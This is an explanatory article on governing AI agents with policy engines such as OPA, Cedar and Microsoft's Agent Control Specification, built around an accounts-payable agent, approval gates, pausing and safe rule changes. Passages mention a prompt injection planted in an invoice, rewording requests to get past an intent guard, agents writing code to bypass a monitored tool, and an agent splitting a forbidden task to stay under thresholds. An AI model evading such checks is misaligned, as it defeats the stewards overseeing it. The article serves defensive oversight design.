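# Governance-as-code dashboards for pausing and auditing AI agents without interrupting operations

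## What it means to govern running agents by code

Governance as code means writing an organisation's rules on permissions, approvals, monitoring and record-keeping in a language that software can evaluate and apply while work is under way. Policy as code is the narrower term for the rules themselves, which are kept under version control like any other program. Companies and public bodies have begun to apply both to AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions that read or change other systems. Each request to a tool, such as one to send an email or pay a supplier, is a tool call.

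The arrangement also needs stewards, the people who watch the agents and have the authority to step in. They work from a screen called a dashboard, where they can approve or refuse a doubtful action, reduce an agent's permissions, or pause and restart the agent, ideally while everything else keeps running. Vendors sell most of the pieces, and researchers have tested some of them. Nobody seems to have published an independent trial of the whole system, so much of the evidence comes from vendors' accounts of their own products.

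A company might run two agents on one platform. Its accounts-payable agent handles 400 invoices a day. It matches each invoice to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and asks the payment system to send the money. A customer-service agent answers questions and issues refunds. One morning, an invoice from a supplier the company has paid for years lists a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or someone may be posing as the supplier to collect the money, and the company can't tell which from the invoice. It wants a person to check before the payment goes out, while the agents keep paying the other 399 invoices and answering customers.

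### Why a written policy comes too late

Long before they had AI agents, finance departments required staff to call a supplier, on a number they already had, before paying into a new account. The rule works because the clerk who makes the payment has read it and can stop.

Copying the same sentence into the agent's instructions would give the company only weak protection. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by two scientists at Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, explains why. The large language model that chooses the agent's next step does not reliably tell commands from data, so an attacker can plant instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). For example, whoever wrote the false account number on the invoice could add a line asking the agent to skip the phone call. The model can also make mistakes without any attack.

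Checking afterwards also fails, because it comes too late to stop a bad payment. According to TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk*, governance programmes were built around review meetings and sign-off emails, whereas agents call tools and trigger downstream systems in milliseconds. At 400 invoices a day, a weekly meeting would cover 2,000 of them, and a bad payment could be several days old by then. A person could just about keep up with the agent's average pace of roughly one invoice every 72 seconds over an eight-hour day, but each payment call finishes before anyone could read it and object.

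Public administrations have the same difficulty. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, found that oversight there relies on separate compliance units and occasional approvals, though agents need continuous supervision. *The Governance Model*, by GovStack, an initiative that writes specifications for digital government, gives a small example of the alternative. Under the traditional approach, a PDF states that an office must keep data for five years. GovStack prefers to have the gateway that handles all requests reject any request to delete a record before the five years are up.

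GovStack also holds that people cannot effectively oversee a transaction while it is happening at machine speed. Yet it requires a stop for human review before any decision in its highest risk class takes effect, including welfare grants, visa approvals and tax audits. (Agents may answer questions about bus timetables freely, while address changes fall in between and require stronger identity checks.) The two positions are compatible only if software decides which cases must wait. A rule stops the case within milliseconds, and an official then takes as long as she needs to review it.

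A person has to write the rules that the software enforces. TechTarget lists the judgements people must still make, including how risky a given system is, how to interpret the law and how much business risk to accept. For example, software can hold every payment to a changed account, but the finance director has to decide whether the hold should apply to a £40 stationery bill.

### From servers to agents

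Governance as code predates AI agents. TechTarget traces it to infrastructure as code, a movement of about a decade ago in which teams stopped configuring servers by hand. They described the state they wanted in a version-controlled file, and automation configured the servers to match. Rules about the servers could then be written in the same kind of file.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) became a common tool for this. It is a policy engine, which is software that takes a proposed action and its context and returns a verdict under the rules. The "agent" in its name does not refer to AI. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a home for open-source cloud software, accepted the project at an early stage (CNCF, 2018) and declared it mature three years later. CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces Open Policy Agent Graduation* (2021) reported more than 90 contributors from about 30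 organisations.

The Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation gives an example with five servers and two security rules: no server reachable from the internet may use unencrypted HTTP, and no server may offer telnet, an old and insecure way of logging in. An engineer writes both rules in OPA's language, Rego, and gives OPA a structured list of the servers, their ports and their networks. OPA works out which ports lead to a public network and returns the two servers that break a rule, a build server that exposes HTTP on a public port and a machine that runs telnet.

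Two features of this design carried over to agents. First, OPA only makes the decision, and the program that queries it carries the decision out. Second, a Rego rule can return any structured data, not just yes or no, so it can return the right decision for the invoice, which is to ask someone rather than pay or refuse.

Amazon's scientists designed a second language, Cedar, for the narrower problem of who may do what. In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue against leaving such rules inside an application's own code. Their example is a to-do list program in which one function checks whether the user is an administrator, the list's owner, a reader or an editor. Omitting a single "not" from those nested conditions lets the wrong people in, and errors of this kind account for four of the 25 most serious software weaknesses of 2023. Auditors have to read the program to learn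 the rule, and changing the rule means changing the program, often in several places. The paper's solution is to replace the conditions with one unchanging call to an engine and keep the rules in a separate file.

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. A rule that forbids a request always overrides one that permits it, regardless of order, and the same request against the same rules and data always gets the same answer. Cutler and colleagues, who designed Cedar, also report that it ran between 42.8 and 80.8 times faster than Rego in their own tests on three example applications. Those tests used ordinary access requests rather than agents.

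According to the AWS post, governance by code can extend from cloud servers to agents because a language model cannot act on the outside world directly. It produces text, and a surrounding program reads the text and calls the tools. Every payment, refund or deletion therefore crosses one boundary, where a check can catch it regardless of why the model requested it. The post's examples include a customer-service agent that refunds more than its limit or looks up one customer's data while dealing with another. AWS also considers giving the agent a fixed script or requiring human approval for every action, but judges neither adequate as a main defence, because a script removes the flexibility that made the agent useful and constant requests wear out the approvers.

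The post also shows that a good rule needs data from outside the agent's control. In its sample policy for bulk discounts, the customer's status comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter, while the order size comes from the model's own tool call. The invoice rule can likewise compare the account number in the agent's payment request with the one in the supplier register. A misled agent can corrupt only the number in its own request, provided it cannot edit the register. AWS's version checks only the tool traffic that passes through its gateway, so the rule never runs if the accounts-payable agent uses some other connection to the bank.

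Products that govern running agents by code are recent. AWS made its agent policy service generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), and a month later Microsoft (2026) released an open-source toolkit that checks agents' actions as they run. The toolkit accepts rules in both Rego and Cedar, so a company that already uses either language to govern its servers can keep using it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents* cites a reported time of under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks. Microsoft has since added an Agent Control Specification, which defines where in an agent's run these checks take place.

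### What has to keep running

Sometimes a steward needs to stop the agent itself, which is harder than holding one action because of how companies run their software. IBM's *The CIO's playbook for managing multi-agent AI systems* describes the problem in terms of containers, the isolated packages in which most cloud software runs. The usual tools for managing them, Docker and Kubernetes, start, stop and restart whole containers. A single container might host "dozens or hundreds" of agent workflows, so shutting it down to halt one faulty workflow halts them all. The shutdown also erases the information that would have explained the fault.

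IBM also argues that seeing a fault does not give anyone control over it. A dashboard may show a workflow stuck in an endless loop when the only way to stop it is to kill the whole process. IBM has a product to sell here, and its article contains no measurements or named incidents. But the argument holds with two workflows as well as with hundreds. If the company's agents share a container, killing the whole process to stop the doubtful payment also cuts off every customer who is mid-conversation.

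"Without interrupting operations" is a loose phrase for what a company wants instead, and it can mean at least three things.

Pausing an agent without interrupting operations can mean that other agents keep running. This requires a control that can stop a single agent, session, tool or permission. IBM asks for controls that pause, resume or end individual workflows. If one of 400 invoices is bad, pausing the accounts-payable agent leaves customer service running but holds up the 399 good invoices, whereas pausing only the bad invoice lets the rest go through.

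Governing running agents by code can mean that an interrupted task can be resumed. A pause keeps the state of the work, whereas a kill switch ends the run and may prevent a new one. Suppose an agent is paused until a supplier confirms a new account. After the confirmation, the agent should continue from the payment step, with the purchase order already matched, and it must not repeat a payment it made just before the pause.

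"Without interrupting operations" can also mean that the service still reaches the people who depend on it. A supplier, for example, does not mind whether an agent or a clerk makes the transfer, as long as the money arrives by the due date. The consultancy Bain recommends falling back to a simpler rule-based mode, or to a human, when confidence in the agent drops.

In practice, a company can achieve one of these without another. It may isolate a doubtful invoice but still pay the supplier three weeks late because nobody is assigned to work through held items. Another company may lose both agents and all their half-finished work, yet make every payment on time because four clerks stayed until nine. When a vendor promises uninterrupted operation, a buyer should ask which of these it means and whether anyone has tested it, since Bain calls an untested stop "at best" a hope.

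### The control tower

The most ambitious version of the idea is in *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Global Government Technology Centre in Berlin that describes public administration rebuilt around agents. One obstacle it identifies is that governments publish laws and entitlements as prose, which software cannot apply or audit. It proposes that the rules also exist as machine-readable decision tables, and that officials test and sign each version and publish it beside the legal text.

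Ilves and colleagues' plan includes an agent registry, a "control tower" for all authorised agents. For each agent, it records what the agent may do, its audit hooks (the points where an inspector can tap into its activity), its rollback history and its kill switches. A companion layer gives the public live logs and dashboards showing uptime, the number of decisions and appeal rates. The plan would let governments rent computing power on the market, but it insists that rules, registries, audit and kill switches remain under public ownership, because these determine what is legally binding and which agents may act.

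This is limited evidence, because the technology chapter gives the registry only two sentences and the white paper says that even the most digitally advanced administrations are only beginning to experiment. A second edition followed in October 2025. According to HaystackID's *The Agentic State*, the new edition adds clear escalation paths to human oversight and quarantine procedures that isolate a compromised system while essential services continue, which is the third kind of continuity applied to a state.

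The registry is needed because a steward cannot pause an agent that nobody knows exists. Organisations often cannot produce a complete list of the agents they run, let alone of what each one can access, according to an article from INFORMS (2026), the American association for operations research.

### One payment, from rule to record

At the company with the two agents, someone in finance writes an approval gate, a rule that holds any payment to an account that differs from the one on file until a steward approves it. When the accounts-payable agent asks the payment system to pay the supplier, the request stops at an enforcement point, the place in the agent's run where an action waits for a verdict. The policy engine compares the two account numbers and returns "escalate". An alert appears on the dashboard with the invoice, both account numbers and the steps the agent has taken so far. While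 the steward phones the supplier, only that invoice is paused. Its state is saved in a checkpoint, a copy from which the work can restart, and the agent goes on to the next invoice. If the supplier doesn't recognize the new account, the steward rejects the payment and may extend the pause to everything from that sender. If the change is genuine, she approves the payment, and the agent resumes from the checkpoint and pays once. The company keeps the trace, a time-ordered record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results, along with the version of the rule, the verdict, the steward's name and the time of her decision.

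## How written rules become checks on each action

Suppose the finance department sets a rule for the accounts-payable agent: a steward must approve any payment above €10,000, and any payment to bank details that changed in the past 30 days. A policy engine such as OPA can evaluate that rule, but OPA has no model of how an agent works, so someone has to decide when to query it, which facts to send and what to do with the result. According to Microsoft, its customers were making these decisions separately for each agent, in prompts, application code and whatever hooks the agent's framework offered. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) puts the decisions in one file, called a manifest, so that a security team can write them once and apply them to agents on different frameworks.

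The specification isn't finished. In June 2026 it stood at version 0.3.1-beta, and according to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* its details may change before general release. Microsoft plans to make it the policy layer of version 5.0 of its open-source toolkit, the Agent Governance Toolkit. A consultancy's assessment, Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit*, advises companies to wait until the toolkit's packages are stable before they commit to it in production. (There is also an Agent Control Standard, a different specification with the same initials, which dates from May 2026 according to Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*.)

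### From proposed payment to verdict

The model proposes a payment, and the program around the model, which ACS calls the host, sends it to the bank. ACS defines eight points in a run at which the host stops and requests a verdict. The company could use them like this:

| Point in the run | What the company could check there |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Has anyone altered the agent's configuration since the last review? |
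| `input` | Is this a request the agent should handle at all? |
| `pre_model_call` | Does the text going to the model include personal data it doesn't need? |
| `post_model_call` | Does the model's reply contain anything the host shouldn't act on? |
| `pre_tool_call` | May this payment go out? |
| `post_tool_call` | Does the tool's result contain data the model shouldn't receive? |
| `output` | Does the final message to the supplier disclose anything confidential? |
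| `agent_shutdown` | Did the run end with every invoice accounted for? |

The payment rule belongs at `pre_tool_call`, before the money leaves the company's account. A check at `post_tool_call` can keep a confidential record from reaching the model, but it can't reverse a transfer.

Say the agent proposes to pay €8,400 to an account that the company added to its supplier register 12 days ago. The host supplies the facts, and ACS arranges them into a standard record for the policy engine:

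```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": {"invoice": "A-2291", "amount_eur": 8400}
  },
  "snapshot": {"account": {"days_on_file": 12}},
  "annotations": {"injection_check": {"score": 0.08}},
  "tool": {"name": "pay_supplier", "clearance": "internal"}
}
```

The `policy_target` is the agent's proposal. The `snapshot` is the wider context that the host supplies, and here it holds the age of the account's entry in the supplier register. The `annotations` hold evidence that Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* collects before the rule runs. ACS allows this evidence to come from a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), a language model acting as a judge, or an outside service. In this example, a classifier has given the invoice a low score for hidden instructions.

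ACS stores nothing between calls, so the host has to send everything the rule needs each time. Given the same manifest, snapshot and evidence, ACS always returns the same verdict. The evidence may vary, though, because a language model acting as a judge can score the same invoice differently if it scores it twice.

Microsoft's announcement listed four verdicts. "Allow" lets the payment through, and "warn" does the same but records a warning. "Deny" blocks it. "Escalate" requires the host to send it to an approval system, or to block it if the company has none. The version inside the toolkit adds a fifth, "transform", which replaces the proposed action with an altered one. For example, in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, an email to a customer contains a tracking code, and the rule blanks out the code before the host sends the message. If the check itself breaks down, ACS returns "deny".

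### The invoice rule in code

In Rego, the finance department's rule could look like this:

```rego
package accounts_payable
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "escalate", "reason": "needs_steward"} if {
  input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
  input.tool.name == "pay_supplier"
  needs_review
}

needs_review if input.policy_target.value.amount_eur > 10000
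needs_review if input.snapshot.account.days_on_file <= 30
```

A payment needs review if it meets the condition in either `needs_review` line. A payment of €2,350 to an account that has been on file for 1,100 days meets neither condition, because the amount is below €10,000 and the account is older than 30 days, so the engine returns the default, "allow". The €8,400 payment is also below €10,000, but its account has been on file for only 12 days, so the engine returns "escalate" and the host holds the payment.

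This version can let through the suspicious invoice from the supplier with a new bank account. That account isn't in the register, so it has no `days_on_file`. In Rego, a comparison with a missing value is undefined, so `needs_review` does not hold. If the invoice is for less than €10,000, the engine allows the payment. Failing closed doesn't help, because the rule ran without error and produced a valid verdict. A safer version defaults to "escalate" for every payment and allows only those of €10,000 or less to an account with more than 30 days on file. A payment with a missing date then goes to the steward.

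Amazon's equivalent, the policy feature of its agent platform Bedrock AgentCore, uses Cedar, so it denies any action that no rule permits. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example with two requirements: only a user called John may process refunds, and refunds may be $500 or less. The accompanying rule permits John's refunds when the amount is `< 500`, so it would block a refund of exactly $500 that the written requirements allow. The error is minor, but it occurs in a one-line rule in the vendor's own teaching example.

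AWS also lets staff describe a rule in plain English, and the service drafts the Cedar code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service then checks the draft against the tool's input format and uses automated reasoning to find rules that permit too much, permit too little or contain conditions that can never be true. This would help a finance department with no programmers, but someone would still have to check that the code matches what the department meant, including details such as "or less".

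AgentCore's Cedar rules return only "allow" or "deny". To have a steward review a payment, the company would have to deny it and have another program turn the denial into a request for approval.

### Guiding the agent as well as stopping it

IBM's researchers count instructions to the model as policies too. Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues (2026), in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents*, describe the policy system of CUGA, IBM's open-source general-purpose agent. It intervenes at five checkpoints:

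- An Intent Guard blocks a forbidden request before the agent starts work.
- A Playbook adds step-by-step instructions to the model's prompt.
- A Tool Guide adds directions or warnings to the description of a tool.
- Tool Approval pauses the run until a person confirms a risky call.
- An Output Formatter puts the final answer into a required form.

Only the Intent Guard and Tool Approval can stop an action. Playbooks and Tool Guides are prompts, so they work only if the model follows them.

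In the team's demonstration, a user asks CUGA to delete every contact in the customer database, and the Intent Guard ends the run. The team then supposes that an attacker gets past the guard by rewording the request, which could well happen because the guard matches keywords and similar meanings. In this scenario, the agent writes code that would drop a database. Before the code runs, Tool Approval scans it for calls to sensitive tools, finds one and waits for a person to approve it. An attacker has less control over the name of the tool than over the wording of the request.

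Shlomov and colleagues measured task success with and without the policy system on two sets of office tasks. OAK has 27 customer-service tasks in health insurance, and BPO has 26 back-office tasks.

| Tasks and model | Success without policies | Success with policies | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAK, GPT-OSS-120B | 75% | 100% | 26,200 | 40,000 |
| OAK, GPT-4.1 | 70% | 96% | 28,200 | 44,000 |
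| OAK, Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 96% | 44,000 | 85,000 |
| BPO, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.2% | 82.3% | 3.7 million | 6.6 million |
| BPO, GPT-4.1 | 28.5% | 66.2% | 2.7 million | 8.8 million |
| BPO, Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.0% | 68.5% | 6.2 million | 9.0 million |

The gains are large, but they are poor evidence that blocking actions or requiring approval helps. In a separate run on BPO with GPT-OSS-120B, the team added policies in stages, and success rose from 46.2% with none to 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. The paper's appendix classes four of the five as Playbooks and one as a Tool Guide, so all five work by instructing the model. One tells the agent to divide a total by the number of job openings when a user asks for an average. The policies also address failures on the same 26 tasks used to score the agent, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tasks.

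The policies also multiplied token use by about 1.5 to 3.3. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes and its provider bills for. Using more of them usually slows a run, but Shlomov and colleagues don't report run times.

### A test of compliance

Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* comes closer to testing whether rules stop violations. It uses a demonstration agent for bank customers and one requirement, that nobody may read or change a sensitive customer's data without verified authorisation. The agent's developers had written a correct check for deposit accounts, but the services added later for loans, brokerage accounts and client records never called it.

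The violation rate was 8% on 72 test prompts. A more defensive prompt reduced it to 6%, and a Rego rule to zero. None of the three versions mishandled legitimate requests. Microsoft wrote the agent, generated the cases with its own tool and scored the results. It presents the figures as an illustration and makes no claim about how often such failures happen in real use.

The rule worked across all the services because it tests a label, `risk_tier`, that every service attached to its records. When a record has no label, the published code treats the customer as "standard" and lets the data through, the same flaw as in the invoice rule. The policy would miss a new service whose developers forgot the label, just as the original check missed loans. The company with the two agents could make a similar mistake with its tools, since a rule that names `pay_supplier` doesn't cover a bulk-payment tool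 added later.

There is less evidence on how much delay the checks add. Microsoft reports that the toolkit's checks take less than a millisecond, but no independent measurement supports that figure. A check that uses a language model as a judge will take much longer than one that compares two numbers, because it has to wait for the model's answer.

### When each step is allowed but the sequence is not

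A €12,000 invoice should go to the steward. If the agent pays it in two instalments of €6,000, to an account that has been on file for years, the rule allows both payments. To catch the split, the rule needs to include the agent's earlier payments on that invoice.

Microsoft gives an example involving Slack, the workplace chat service. An agent may safely use its Slack login to post a meeting summary, but once it has read a confidential document, it could use the same login to leak the contents. Ordinary access control can check whether the agent may post to Slack, but not what it read beforehand.

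Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, subtitled "Policies on Paths", put this into a formula. Each policy is a function that returns a number between 0 and 1:

`π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

`A` is the agent and its registered details, such as its purpose and owner. `P` is the path so far, meaning the completed steps with their inputs and outputs. `s*` is the action the agent proposes to take next. `Σ` is a record shared across all the organisation's agents. The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, and always returns 0 or 1. A prompt makes bad paths less likely but doesn't evaluate any of them, so it isn't a case of the function.

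Their example of a policy against data leaks shows why the path matters. Suppose the company labels its data from 0 (public) to 4 (secret), and supplier bank details have label 3. The accounts-payable agent may read the supplier register and send email to suppliers. The policy returns 0 for any action that stays inside the company. For an external message, it returns the highest label of any data the agent has accessed so far, divided by 4, the highest possible label.

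If the agent emails a supplier first and reads the register afterwards, the email scores 0/4 and the read also scores 0. If it reads the register first, the email scores 3/4. Only the order differs, since the permissions and actions are identical. Access control would return 0 for every step in either order.

An organisation will have many policies, so Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

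`v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)`

Suppose another policy limits a run to 50 steps and returns a score that rises evenly towards 1, so that it returns 0.2 at step 10. The email's combined score is then 1 − (0.25 × 0.8), or 0.80. The organisation sets the thresholds at which the engine lets an action pass, pauses it (perhaps to ask a person) or ends the task. Blocking every action would prevent all violations but also stop all work, so the authors aim to get as much useful work as possible from all the agents while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit.

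The formula for the combined score gives a true probability only if the violations are independent. Two policies that respond to the same fact will count it twice. Small scores also add up: ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of about 0.40, which may stop an action that no single policy would have. Kaptein and colleagues list this among their open problems. They also concede that a score of 0.75 can't yet be read as a 75% chance of a violation, because nobody has enough labelled records of real runs to calibrate the numbers. In the example, it is just a ratio of two labels. Their paper is conceptual and contains no experiments.

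Most practical rules don't need such numbers. According to the paper, the large majority will probably be yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person has approved the action or whether the run has passed a limit. The engine can keep a few running values for each task, such as the highest label so far, and update them after every step instead of rereading the whole path. Rules that depend only on the agent, such as a check that nobody has changed its definition since it was registered, can run once, before the task starts.

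The engine needs the shared record `Σ` to catch problems that don't show up in any single agent's path. If two copies of the accounts-payable agent each pay half of the €12,000 invoice, each path shows only an ordinary €6,000 payment. The problem is more serious at a bank, where takeover advisers must not pass what they know to traders. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal might delegate a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so the engine can detect the breach only if it tracks both.

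ACS can support such rules if the host includes the history in the snapshot, with labels that show where data came from. The host's developers then have to keep that history accurately. AgentCore's rules, as AWS documents them, depend only on the user's identity and login details, the tool, and the inputs to the current call. A rule about reading the register and then sending an email would need another program to add the earlier step to the request.

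### Checks that the agent can skip

All of this assumes that the check takes place. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent itself calls the policy engine and could skip the call. They call it enforced when the engine sits between the agent and its tools, so every action must pass through it. In their view, only enforced compliance gives guarantees that an outsider can verify. Kaptein and Khan have a commercial interest in this argument because both are affiliated with Kyvvu, which is developing a policy engine. In Kyvvu's design, agents call the engine before each step. By the paper's definition, this is enforcement only if an agent cannot act without making the call.

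In Microsoft's tutorial, the host sends email through a function called `run_tool()`, which obtains a verdict before it runs the email function. But the check is voluntary in practice, because the email function is ordinary code that another line in the same program could call directly. The company can prevent this for payments by giving the bank's credentials only to a separate program that performs the check. The accounts-payable agent would then be unable to make a payment without going through the check.

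Agents that write and run their own code are harder to contain. Kaptein and colleagues describe one that writes a small function to send email, bypassing the email tool that the company monitors. They recommend that organisations restrict code execution in high-risk work or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to other systems. They also assume that agents do not plan around the rules. An agent that remembered its past scores could learn to split a forbidden task into steps that each stay under the threshold.

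### What resists being written as a rule

Some duties are too vague to code as written. A finance department might tell its clerks to query anything that "looks odd" or to treat small suppliers fairly, and an experienced clerk can act on that. A programmer has to replace such instructions with narrower, measurable rules, such as paying suppliers with fewer than 50 employees within 14 days.

The engine also can't observe some of an action's effects. At the time of the check, it has the action's inputs but not its result. A single action may contain several operations. If an agent writes a script and the host treats running it as one step, the script could pay an invoice, alter the supplier register and email a customer list after only one check. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a sandbox that reports each operation inside the script as a separate step, but they say that connecting one to the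 policy engine is an unsolved problem.

Some checks need facts that only a fallible classifier can supply. Microsoft's bank test included customers who tried to pressure the agent by claiming an authority they couldn't prove. Their requests were otherwise well formed, and no field in the record separated them from honest ones. Microsoft therefore compared a stricter prompt with a classifier on 120 new cases. Both eliminated the observed violations, but the agent mishandled 47% of legitimate requests with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier. The classifier did not raise the error rate, which was also 27% before any change, but that rate is still poor.

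AgentCore can also use classifiers. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer generated a Cedar rule that forbids a request when AWS's content filter detects violence. The rule always follows the filter's result, but that result can be wrong. An invoice rule that depends on a fraud score would have the same limitation.

### Policy Cards

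An organisation has to write down duties as well as permissions. A bank, for example, must notify customers, obtain their consent and keep evidence that it did so. In *Policy Cards*, Mavračić (2025) proposes a standard file that records both for a particular agent. The file lists the laws and internal policies that apply, the actions the agent may take, the duties it must always perform, the events it must log and the people who review them. Each rule about an action allows it, denies it or requires escalation. Software can check that the file is complete, and version control shows what changed between versions.

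His example for a retail bank's payments agent shows the level of detail involved. The card allows a payment of up to £2,000 to a known payee if the customer has passed identity checks, the sanctions search is clear, the device is reasonably trusted and the risk score is below 0.70. It escalates a payment with a higher risk score, or a first payment of £1,000 or more to a new payee. It denies any payment to a sanctioned party. The duties include notifying users about fees and limits and recording their consent. The bank must keep the logs for 90 days and review its fraud detectors every 14 days. The targets are a violation rate of 1% and a timely response to 95% of escalations.

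Turning a written rule into an automated check moves much of the difficulty into the check's inputs. A bank's duty to watch for suspicious payments becomes a comparison between a risk score and 0.70, so the judgement now lies in how the score is calculated. The threshold is at least written down, so an auditor can question it.

The published rules also leave gaps and can conflict. A £3,000 payment to a known payee with a low risk score and no warning signs matches none of them, because it is too large for automatic approval and no rule escalates or denies it. A payment from an unexpected location can match both "allow" and "escalate". Mavračić presents these as selected rules, so the full card may resolve both cases. But the checks he describes for the file concern its form, such as whether the end date follows the start date and whether each rule has a permitted effect. They do not test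 whether the rules cover every payment or contradict one another.

Mavračić expects either the agent or a separate gateway to apply the card. If the agent interprets its own card, compliance is voluntary in Kaptein and colleagues' sense, however precise the card is. He leaves translating cards into Rego or Cedar to future work, so a bank with a valid card would still have to rewrite its payment rules in one of those languages before OPA or AgentCore could apply them.

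## Changing a rule safely while agents are working

Suppose the finance department discovers one morning that the accounts-payable agent has paid three invoices from a fake supplier. Each was for between €4,000 and €9,000, and someone had added the supplier's account to the register months earlier, so neither condition in the approval rule applied. Stopping the agent would also delay all legitimate invoices. The department could instead lower the approval limit from €10,000 to €2,000 at noon and keep the agent running.

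A steward can intervene through a rule change like this, tightening a limit or withdrawing a tool while every agent keeps working within the new limits. Rule changes take effect quickly, and so do any mistakes in them. AWS keeps AgentCore's rules outside the agent's code, so security staff can change them without touching the agent, and changes take effect after a few seconds, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. OPA loads new rules without a restart and enforces them immediately, according to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*.

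### The new limit at noon

How much work the lower limit creates depends on the size of the invoices. Assume that the agent's 400 daily invoices arrive evenly between 9:00 and 17:00 and that a typical day looks like this:

| Invoice amount | Invoices a day | Of these, to recently changed accounts | Approvals at a €10,000 limit | Approvals at a €2,000 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to €2,000 | 300 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
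| €2,000 to €10,000 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Over €10,000 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 4 | 24 | 103 |

Approvals rise from 3 an hour to about 13. If each one takes five minutes, the steward's work grows from 15 minutes an hour to 64, which is more than one person can do. Honest suppliers would wait longer for their money even though the rule contains no error. The department can find this out before noon by trying the rule on last week's payments.

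### From edit to enforcement

Styra, which employed several of OPA's maintainers, describes the usual process for changing a rule in its *OPA Control Plane Documentation*. The change begins as an edit to a file in Git, a version-control system. Colleagues review the edit, automated tests run, and the company using OPA merges the change into separate branches for development, staging and production in turn. Each merge builds a new bundle, the package in which OPA receives its rules and data. The documentation warns that an edit to a shared library affects every bundle that refers to it, so a reviewer needs to check what else uses the approval limit.

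A bundle can carry a digital signature and a revision identifier, such as the hash of the Git commit it came from. If OPA requires a signature and can't verify the one on a new bundle, it keeps using the old bundle and reports the failure.

Reviewers can easily misjudge what a small edit does. For rules in Cedar, software can check every possible request. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that translates two sets of rules into formulas and gives them to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For the new limit, the solver looks for a payment that the new rules allow and the old ones deny:

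`amount ≤ 2000 and not (amount ≤ 10000)`

No amount satisfies this, which proves that the new rules allow no payment that the old rules denied. The reverse search finds payments that only the old rules allow, such as one of €2,001. The tool therefore classifies the new rules as "less permissive". It can also return "more permissive", "equivalent", or "incomparable", which applies when each set allows something the other denies. A steward who meant only to lower a limit and gets "incomparable" has made a mistake.

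AWS demonstrates this with a photo-sharing site. One rule lets people view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits it into three simpler rules, one of which forbids access to private photos. Although the new version looks the same, the tool reports it as less permissive because the prohibition also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. After the developer rewrites the prohibition as an exception to the public-image rule, the tool reports the new version as equivalent to the original.

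In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) verified five analyses of this kind at AWS, including whether two sets of rules are equivalent and whether a set denies everything. Her proofs show that the analyses miss no violation and raise no false alarm, provided the solver is correct and the data is well formed. The proofs cover a model written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. AWS runs a Rust translation of the model and compares the two daily on random tests. On eight example applications, the median query took under 40 milliseconds to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

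The idea is about twenty years old. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis* introduced Margrave, a program that compared two versions of an access policy and could list the requests that had changed from "deny" to "permit". Such a comparison does not show whether €2,000 is a sensible limit, or that 79 more payments a day will need approval. To count those extra approvals, the department needs records of real payments.

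Teams can test a new rule by replaying past actions against it. Aegis, a small open-source project, does this with an agent's audit log and counts the actions that the new rules would newly block. Lakera (2026), which sells filters for AI systems, has a similar simulator on its dashboard that shows a steward how a stricter setting would have treated past traffic. OPA Control Plane also has a replay command, which tests 100 past decisions by default. But the command needs decision logs from Styra's older commercial product. Styra recommends it mainly for companies moving away from that product, and advises them to write tests instead in the long run.

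Tests should include incomplete data. If someone leaves out the data file that holds the €2,000 limit, the amount check fails silently, as the age check did for an account with no date, and large payments go through without approval. Replaying last week's payments would reveal this, because approvals would fall from 24 a day to 4.

### Running the rule without enforcing it

Replay covers only past activity, so the next step is to run the new rule on live requests and record its decisions without enforcing them. AWS calls this log-only mode. The old rules still decide each request, while AgentCore counts "decision flips", which are requests whose outcome the new rule would have changed. According to AWS, a sustained count of zero indicates that enforcing the rule will not block current traffic. But the department expects the invoice limit to produce about 79 flips a day, so a count of zero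 for that rule would suggest that it is checking the wrong field.

The way Cedar combines rules makes this mistake easy. Suppose the active rule permits payments up to €10,000, and the department adds a log-only rule that permits payments up to €2,000. The count stays at zero, because the active rule already permits everything the new one does. To test a lower limit, the department has to write it as a prohibition, here in simplified form:

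```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay_supplier", resource)
when { context.input.amount_eur > 2000 };
```

AgentCore also compares each log-only rule with the active rules separately, so it doesn't test two new rules together, even if they work only as a pair. Once the prohibition is active, the company's own program still has to turn each denial into an approval request.

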